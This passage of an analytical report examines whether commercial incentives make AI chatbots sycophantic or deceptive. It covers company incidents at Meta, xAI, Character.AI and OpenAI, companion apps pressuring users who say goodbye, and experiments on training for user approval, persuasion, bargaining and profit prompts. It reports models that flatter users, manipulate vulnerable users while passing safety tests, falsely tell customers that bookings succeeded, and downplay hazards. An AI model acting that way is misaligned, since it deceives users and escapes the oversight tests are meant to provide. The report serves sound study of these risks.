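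Even so, the order is narrow. It lasts five years, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). It would not have protected Wongbandue, an adult whom a chatbot deceived. Later that August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, about 1% of its market value, to settle similar claims by 51 other attorneys general. Torrez complained that this settlement lacked New Mexico's ban on romantic chats with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

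### xAI's companions and the time people spend with Grok

In 2023 Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission in favour of profit.

Dropping PBC status probably made little practical difference at xAI, since hardly anyone can enforce a PBC's duties and Musk controlled the company either way. But it is evidence that PBC status is a weak commitment, because a founder could drop it without the public noticing for more than a year. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate its change of structure with two attorneys general.

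In July 2025 xAI added companions to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Users could raise an affection score by talking to her, and a high score unlocked more sexual behaviour. Users said they had extracted instructions from the product that told the model to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship. If the instructions are genuine, xAI deliberately wrote the character to draw users in emotionally, and the model did not need to learn this from a reward signal.

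The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pushed staff to increase "user active seconds", the time people spent in conversation with Grok. It also reported that xAI had loosened limits on sexual material as part of an effort to make Grok more popular. This is stronger evidence of a business target than exists for most developers, because the measure is conversation time itself. However, the report relies on insiders and includes no test of whether Grok became less truthful as a result.

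The worst harm at xAI occurred in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when people used Grok on the social network X to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI had released a popular feature without adequate safeguards, but the episode is not evidence of flattery or false answers.

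SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since listed its shares. Public shareholders now stand to gain if Grok grows, though it is one product alongside the company's launches and satellite internet. But they might object to another scandal, since they would share the cost of any fines.

### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI depends on companions far more than Meta or xAI does. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021. Its users create characters for each other to talk to, and the company earns money from advertising and a subscription of about $10 a month. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders.

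That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after months of conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the product drew him into a sexualised and emotionally dependent relationship. A company spokesperson declined to discuss the suit with Horwitz, but said Character.AI prominently tells users that its characters are not real people and has put safeguards on their conversations with children. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued, including the family of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

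Garcia's complaint also alleged that characters had presented themselves as real people and even as a licensed psychotherapist. A user who believes such a claim is wrong about who is advising him, even if the advice is kind and accurate. A label saying that everything is fiction helps only if he believes the label over the character.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It limited their chat time at first, then ended the chats the next month. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Those cases will therefore end without a verdict on whether the chatbot caused the deaths, and the public may never see the internal documents that a trial would have produced.

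Character.AI had said that minors were under a tenth of its users, so the ban probably cost it less revenue than the headlines suggested, though it also lost users who might have paid as adults. No trustee or foundation forced the ban, but the company was facing lawsuits, regulators and proposed legislation, which suggests that liability can restrain a company without a special ownership structure. However, the lawsuits came after the deaths. Liability also works best where the victim is a child and the harm is obvious, and few people will sue over a companion chatbot that agreed with them too often.

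### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI, Replika and Chai. The apps responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases according to one version of the paper, and 43% according to another. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt them by going. Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or acted out holding the user back. One app, the wellness product Flourish, did none of this.

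The audit cannot establish why the characters behaved this way. A developer might have rewarded them for prolonging conversations. The models could also have picked up the habit, without any commercial aim, from novels and chat logs in which people often protest when someone they love leaves. Distinguishing these explanations would require the companies' training records.

De Freitas and his colleagues then tested the effect in experiments with 3,300 American adults, varying how a chatbot replied when participants said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. The multiple is so large partly because someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to write more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

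The same tactics made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. Hints about something the user would miss provoked less resentment. A company that measured only the number of messages would keep the tactics, while one that tracked its customers for a year might drop the crudest tactics and keep the hints. Participants in an experiment have no long attachment to the character, so a lonely person who has talked to it every night for months could react quite differently.

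None of this measures truthfulness. The researchers counted attempts to pressure users, not false statements, although a chatbot that claims it will be lonely is probably saying something false about itself. An app could stop pressuring users when they say goodbye and still agree with all their mistaken beliefs, while a companion that is always accurate might still beg them to stay.

### What the law requires

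California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Public benefit corporation law gives no such right to sue to the people a company promises to benefit.

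According to Horwitz, Maine and New York also require disclosure that a chatbot is not a real person. New York requires it at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Horwitz also reports that Meta supported a federal bill to ban state regulation of AI, which failed in Congress. By August 2026 Torrez was drafting bills for New Mexico that would cover chatbots, according to Fortune (2026). Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected other attorneys general to turn their attention to chatbots too.

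Disclosure addresses one falsehood, the pretence of being human, but requiring a notice at the start might not have saved Wongbandue, because his chat already had one. A reminder after three hours of conversation would probably have come too late, since his whole correspondence with Billie ran to only about a thousand words. A rule that a chatbot must answer truthfully when asked whether it is real would have fitted his case much better.

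California's law does not prohibit the emotional pressure that De Freitas and his colleagues found. An early draft would have required operators to prevent reward schemes that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement, according to TechCrunch. The law also does not require a companion's other statements to be accurate. A general duty of accuracy would be hard to write for a product that plays fictional and historical characters. Legislators could more easily require accuracy when a companion leaves the role-play to discuss a user's medicine or money.

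### OpenAI's erotic mode

OpenAI considered entering part of this market. In October 2025, when the nonprofit still controlled the whole company, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He presented this as treating adults like adults. OpenAI then postponed the feature. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

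It is hard to credit the charity for the contrast with xAI. Nonprofit control did not stop Altman from announcing the plan, and the reported objections came partly from investors. They may have feared for OpenAI's reputation, or thought that its staff should work on something more profitable. Their interest in profit seems to have favoured restraint here, perhaps because OpenAI sells to schools and businesses that would not want its name associated with erotica. The decision concerned only sexual content, so ChatGPT could still be warm and was still subject to OpenAI's targets for use.

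## Experiments on training models for user approval

Company records can show that managers wanted people to use a chatbot more, but they rarely show whether this made the chatbot less truthful. Researchers can partly test this by training models on user approval in a laboratory, with no product to sell. If those models also learn to flatter and deceive, a company can produce such a model without a profit motive, and a charity that trained its chatbot the same way would have the same problem.

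### What raters reward

Much of the debate goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In some trials, the user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution and said they liked or disliked it. In others, the user asked a factual question and then objected to the answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The user also hesitantly suggested wrong answers, or asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet.

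All five assistants tended to defer to the user. Their comments on a text became more positive when the user liked it and more negative when the user didn't. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and a wrong suggestion reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%. When the user named the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although the researchers had checked that they could identify each poem's author. All five models are long out of date, but the researchers' explanation of the behaviour is still influential.

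To investigate why models tend to agree with users, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. Training on these choices should therefore favour answers that are true and agree with the user, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

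Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the flattering answer, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. People hired to judge the answers also chose the truth less reliably when the misconception was harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so they may have chosen the flattering answer because it convinced them. A company can therefore end up rewarding flattery because its raters don't know the correct answer, even if they don't enjoy being flattered.

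Optimising answers against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased two kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. The study therefore only partly supported the claim that training models for human approval makes them sycophantic.

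### How later research changed the explanation

Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

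The results were more worrying than these averages when users made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two collections also differ in their questions and models, so the gap may not be due to the raters alone. But Chatbot Arena voters resemble ChatGPT users pressing the thumbs-up button more closely than hired raters do. A company that relies more on its users' reactions may therefore be using a bad guide for personal advice, where flattery can do a lot of damage.

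In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After training on examples of good answers, but before any training on preferences, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. By that stage, scores on the self-image test had risen from 41–53% in the original text predictors to roughly 75–84%.

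Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and sometimes reduced it. For example, SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers in 53.4% of cases before preference training and 48.0% afterwards. OLMo 3's largest later increase in sycophancy, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came after a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, which has no obvious connection with user approval.

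Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. This is plausible for these models, though SmolLM3's score on the opinion test was already 91.8% before preference training, so it had little room to rise. The developers also used prepared datasets, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4o on choices that ChatGPT's users made millions of times a day. The study is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without being rewarded for approval, but much weaker evidence that rewarding approval heavily would be harmless.

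### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such a reward more directly. They started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the updated model. The model could discover new tactics only through random variation in its own replies.

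The experiment had four settings:

- a therapy-style chat with someone tempted by drugs, violence or theft;
- a booking service whose booking tool failed without the customer seeing it;
- advice for someone wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- political questions from people with strong opinions.

At first, all the simulated users in each setting rewarded the harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

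Because not everyone who asks a chatbot for help wants encouragement to take drugs, the researchers made only some of the users in the therapy setting gullible or dependent, and gave the model background information that let it recognise them. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

Suppose each of 100 users gives 1 point for a reply they like and takes away 1 point for one they dislike. Ninety-eight of them like honest advice and two like encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, and one that encourages everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it likes scores 100. Training favours this last model because the score does not count the harm to the two users it encourages. An A/B test of user satisfaction would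 also record the change from 96 to 100 as a small improvement.

As the first of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even without these examples, the tests often failed to detect a problem, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

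The second safeguard used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave the filter a set of written principles and another that trained the model against the conversations the filter rejected. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk customers out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

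These results depend on simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training can do if a few people give such feedback, but nobody has measured how many real users would. If 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users did, that would be 24 million people. OpenAI also combines user feedback with rewards for qualities such as correctness, while the simulated ratings were the main influence on this model's behaviour. Still, the results suggest that the standard sycophancy test OpenAI lacked in April 2025 might not have detected flattery aimed at a small group.

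A real assistant can remember earlier conversations with its users, which may give it plenty of information for telling them apart. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with no further training. A long analytical text unrelated to the user slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the length of the added material did not cause the increase.

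### Warmth and factual error

A company that distrusts thumbs ratings might still want a friendlier chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training a model to use a warmer tone can by itself make it less accurate. They took 3,667 messages and replies from real chatbot conversations and had the replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on them: Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama.

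The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
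| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The difference between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without personal remarks. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it seems to describe the worse cases.

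Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and across tests these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

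The researchers did not reward these models for approval or intend the rewriting to introduce errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften unpleasant truths to protect a relationship, so a model may have learned from human writing to associate warmth with softening the truth. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. It also doesn't show that a company has to choose between warmth and accuracy, because the researchers trained for warmth without adding a reward for accuracy. But a company could make a model less accurate through a change that its product team considered purely stylistic.

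### How flattery changed people's view of a quarrel

Users may not object to the result. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a conflict with someone else. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

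Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read an AI answer that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference in average ratings between people who received the flattering version and those who received the critical one.

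| Rating | Someone else's conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People who received flattery were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change, yet they preferred the flattering model. Controlling for personality, age and attitudes to AI made little difference. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and find that even one conversation can reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

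The second experiment's critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", but an honest adviser wouldn't treat everyone that way. Its harshness may explain some of the flattering chatbot's lead, and a fair adviser might have been as popular as the flatterer. Harshness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the flattering answers had the same lead in ratings of quality and likely reuse in the first experiment, where both kinds of answer were written in the same style and the critical verdict matched the Reddit community's. Neither experiment followed people afterwards to see whether they apologised or came back to the chatbot.

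If people behave as they said they would, a company has two reasons to keep a flattering model. Higher ratings would increase the model's reward in training, and more return visits would look like better retention in an A/B test. The ratings would not include the views of other people affected, such as a friend who never gets an apology. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many of them may not have realised they were being flattered.

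Cheng and colleagues go too far when they say developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy. Ridicule made OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update, and lawsuits have given it another reason to be careful. But these incentives work best when flattery is embarrassing or causes obvious harm. A slightly one-sided answer about a quarrel with a sister is unlikely to lead to ridicule or a lawsuit.

### Whether flattery loses customers in the end

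A company that looked beyond the first rating might find that honest advice kept more customers. OpenAI made a similar argument when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this is hard. Suppose a user exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot about quitting her job, quits, and regrets it six months later. The company will probably never find out. If it does, it will have one piece of information about 200 replies and can't easily tell which of them mattered, or whether she would have quit anyway. A thumbs rating arrives at once and applies to a particular reply, so it is much easier to use in training.

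Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that helps them think, or one that challenges them, and could always overrule it. The company would ask follow-up questions to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards a goal. This would be a useful product, but the people who most need to hear that they are wrong may be the least likely to choose it. Long-term satisfaction also doesn't guarantee that an answer was true. A man who wrongly blames his brother for a quarrel may remain satisfied for life with that explanation and with the chatbot that supported it.

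Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users complained that ChatGPT praised ordinary questions, approved bad business ideas and agreed with every correction. Some wrote instructions telling it to challenge them, and others switched to a competitor. One user was pleased when Grok told them their joke was rude.

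About 10% of the discussion was positive about flattery or related behaviour, compared with about 9.5% that expressed serious concern. The researchers used keyword lists, so these counts are rough, and people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users. Some of those who valued ChatGPT's validation were dealing with trauma or isolation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse. They may have been right to value it, since supporting someone who has been badly treated is not sycophancy.

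Dissatisfied users probably put more pressure on companies to remove obvious flattery than to make their models truthful. People easily notice when every answer begins by calling their question brilliant, but they are less likely to notice when a calm, well-argued answer leaves out the other side. A company could remove the compliments, satisfy many of its critics, and still have a model that agrees with users when they are wrong.

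The third reply is that developers can train sycophancy away. They can certainly reduce it. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a model instructed to flatter produced 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model scored them. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Choosing a truthful answer whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often ranked sycophantic answers above truthful ones. Adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation given to the reward model improved its choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking preference data for cases where the user is wrong and adjusting its balance so that training does not reward agreement in those cases.

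These methods require the developer to look for the problem and accept that some users may prefer the old model. They also work best on the kinds of sycophancy that tests already measure. Williams and colleagues' safety examples made their model score better on such tests, but it continued to manipulate the users it had learned to target.

### Flattery that nobody intended

Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study thought that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT flatter them to keep them engaged and win subscribers, and one compared this to the design of social media. Others called the flattery a side effect of training on human ratings, or said that the model had learned it from a society that prefers validation to facts. A few blamed users for asking leading questions or rewarding praise. These beliefs reflect people's distrust of the company, but they are not evidence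 of its motives.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that the word "sycophancy" confuses the issue. A sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and in their view a language model has no interests to advance. They would call the model "complacent" and keep "sycophantic" for developers who deliberately use agreement to hold on to customers. A well-meaning team can also produce a complacent model if it rewards short-term satisfaction, because agreeing with the user will often be the easiest way for the model to score well. Its chatbot might give the same answers as one designed to hold on to customers, so reading the conversations would not reveal the developers' motives.

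Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one way good intentions could have this effect. Developers increasingly use an AI judge to score answers against written criteria. The researchers had such a judge turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played these values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had selected values they expected to cause problems. Values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. But a developer could easily include empathy among its criteria without realising that this might encourage flattery.

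The business model still matters when flattery is unintended. Germani and Spitale point out that correcting users works against a company's goals when it judges its product by engagement and retention. If engineers produce a flattering version by accident, managers may still release it to meet a growth target. Other researchers have brought the commercial motive into training by making models compete for sales or votes.

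Germani and Spitale's classification covers developers who produce a complacent model by accident, those who exploit one, and those who deliberately train against complacency. It has no separate category for a developer who discovers unintended flattery in a model and keeps the model anyway. OpenAI was in this position when it replaced the April 2025 update with an earlier version that it knew was somewhat sycophantic.

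## Experiments that give models a commercial goal

A model can get a commercial goal from training that rewards it for what sells, or from an instruction such as "maximize profitability" in a business's system prompt. The profit may go to a developer such as OpenAI, which earns money from the model itself, or to a deploying business, such as a bank or an online shop, which wants to make money from a product it builds on someone else's model. Deploying businesses mostly rely on instructions, which are easy to write, but they can also train a model on their own results. A foundation or trust that controls the developer does not control what those businesses want.

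Training models on user approval can make them flatter users even when nobody is trying to make money. Researchers have since added customers, prices and bonuses to experiments to see how else the models' behaviour changes.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

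The audience was another AI model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters with short biographies. One sample character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two versions of its message about each product, candidate or article. Every character commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that most characters chose and the reasoning the model wrote before it. This resembles OpenAI's reported practice of training GPT-4o on the answers that ChatGPT users preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, which can show which part of a pitch worked in a way that their choices alone can't.

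The trained models then competed with the originals on new material. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the contests, so a model that wins 56% has gained 6 points. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. In sales, it looked for anything that might count as deceptive under American consumer law, and in the other two tasks for numbers that did not appear in the source. In each pair of figures below, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

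| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Selling | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Campaigning | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Campaigning | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Posting | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
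| Posting | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

The abstract makes these results look more dramatic than they are by pairing figures from different training methods or models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gained 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model and method.

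The 14.0% rise is small in absolute terms. The rate went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more deceptive pitch in every 300. Even this increase is doubtful. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three checks the original and trained models both scored 2.54%. Most of the reported rise comes from one unusually low score for the original model.

The change in Qwen's posts is much clearer. About 1 in 60 contained an unsupported number before training, and about 1 in 21 after training with text feedback. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the post said 80. But Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more likes, so training a model to please an audience does not always make it less truthful.

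El and Zou also counted populist language, such as promises to "take back" the country, and encouragement of dangerous acts. Both increased, though neither is necessarily untruthful.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. Unsupported numbers did not increase on average in campaign statements but rose by 9% in posts, with large differences between models. Encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. This second test gives better evidence on sales than the headline figure. When Llama learned from text feedback, its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. Each model was checked three times, and the trained model's lowest rate was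 above the original's highest.

The paper's title implies that the models won customers by giving up honesty, but the results don't establish this. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales by more than half, yet Qwen won hardly any more customers. A model might learn a livelier style that attracts buyers and produces more invented details as a side effect. To test this, researchers could show the audience true and false versions of the same lively pitch.

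### Training a model to bargain

The simulated shoppers had to choose one of the two pitches and could not decline to buy, and price played no part. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) instead trained a model to seek simulated financial gain. A buyer and a seller, both AI models, exchanged messages and offers over everyday goods such as rice or soap. Each had a private price limit. If a bag of rice is worth $2 to the buyer and the seller could get $1 for it elsewhere, any price between the two benefits both, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $1 difference. The training reward was the share of this gain that the model secured.

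Before any such training, the researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models that knew the other side's limit tended to mislead it about their own. An AI judge gave them between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means keeping quiet without lying. Even so, the side that knew less usually got the better price, apparently because it opened with ambitious offers and the better-informed side gave way.

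The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B as a seller facing an untrained buyer. Prices rose by 35% to 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and the seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer. Training the model as a buyer also improved its deals and reduced its honesty. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and buyer and seller together gained less than before.

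This is stronger evidence than El and Zou's that training for money can make a model less honest, because the reward was profit and the fall in honesty was larger. But it does not show that dishonesty earned the extra money. In one example from the model that learned both roles, the offers became more aggressive while the messages stayed bland and polite. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models that were allowed to deceive lied more often but were no more successful. If lying adds little to profit, a developer may be able to train it away without losing much money.

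The bargaining result may also overstate the danger. People who haggle often bluff about the most they will pay, and few would consider this as bad as lying about the product. The models never bargained with the same partner twice, so a seller could not lose repeat business by being dishonest. The researchers trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### A profit objective in the prompt

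In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested what happens when a business tells a model to pursue profit. Eight models from eight developers played the financial assistant of a fictional maker of household cleaning products. In each trial, the model read one document containing an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from an employee.

In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator said there were still too few to require telling the board. In another, near misses were concentrated on one shift, and the manager said this was because its workers were good at reporting them. In the third, a bathroom cleaner scored right on the boundary for a stronger eye-irritation warning, but the company's regulatory expert thought the stronger warning was unnecessary.

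In a third of the trials, the prompt stated no objective. In another third, it gave the model the main objective of maximising the company's profitability, with instructions neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks. The remaining trials used the same objective but spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Three documents, eight models and 50 repetitions gave 1,200 trials of each kind, or 3,600 in all. Three AI judges decided by majority whether each answer was "permissive", meaning that the model accepted the reassurance and did not flag the concern.

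The profit objective increased the share of permissive answers by 6.8 percentage points. The share of answers that recommended telling the board fell by 13.9 points, from 74.4% to 60.5%, or about 167 fewer warnings in 1,200 trials. The effects were smaller when the prompt also spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake: permissive answers rose by 5.4 points and warnings fell by 8.4. The fall in warnings is the more reliable result because each model had to state whether the board should know, so a judge had little to interpret.

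The models acknowledged the danger in their written reasoning in more than 99% of trials, with or without a profit objective. But with the objective, the share of trials in which they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the share in which they used them to support a warning fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, so the reason the recommendations changed is less certain than the change itself.

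It is debatable whether the models became less truthful, because the documents were deliberately ambiguous and a sensible reviewer could have chosen to escalate the hazard or not. When the hazard was unmistakable, every model escalated it, whatever its objective. The severity ratings are more troubling, because models with a profit objective rated the same facts as less serious. A board that relied on these ratings would get a more favourable picture without knowing why. However, the form did not define "severity", and a model told to pursue profit might reasonably take it to mean damage to the business rather than danger to people.

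The main experiment also had a flaw. Its prompt combined the profit objective with advice about not escalating routine matters, and that advice alone could have made models more relaxed. In a second experiment, with 3,240 trials on four models, So removed the advice and varied only the objective. One version of the objective covered only safety and served as a control.

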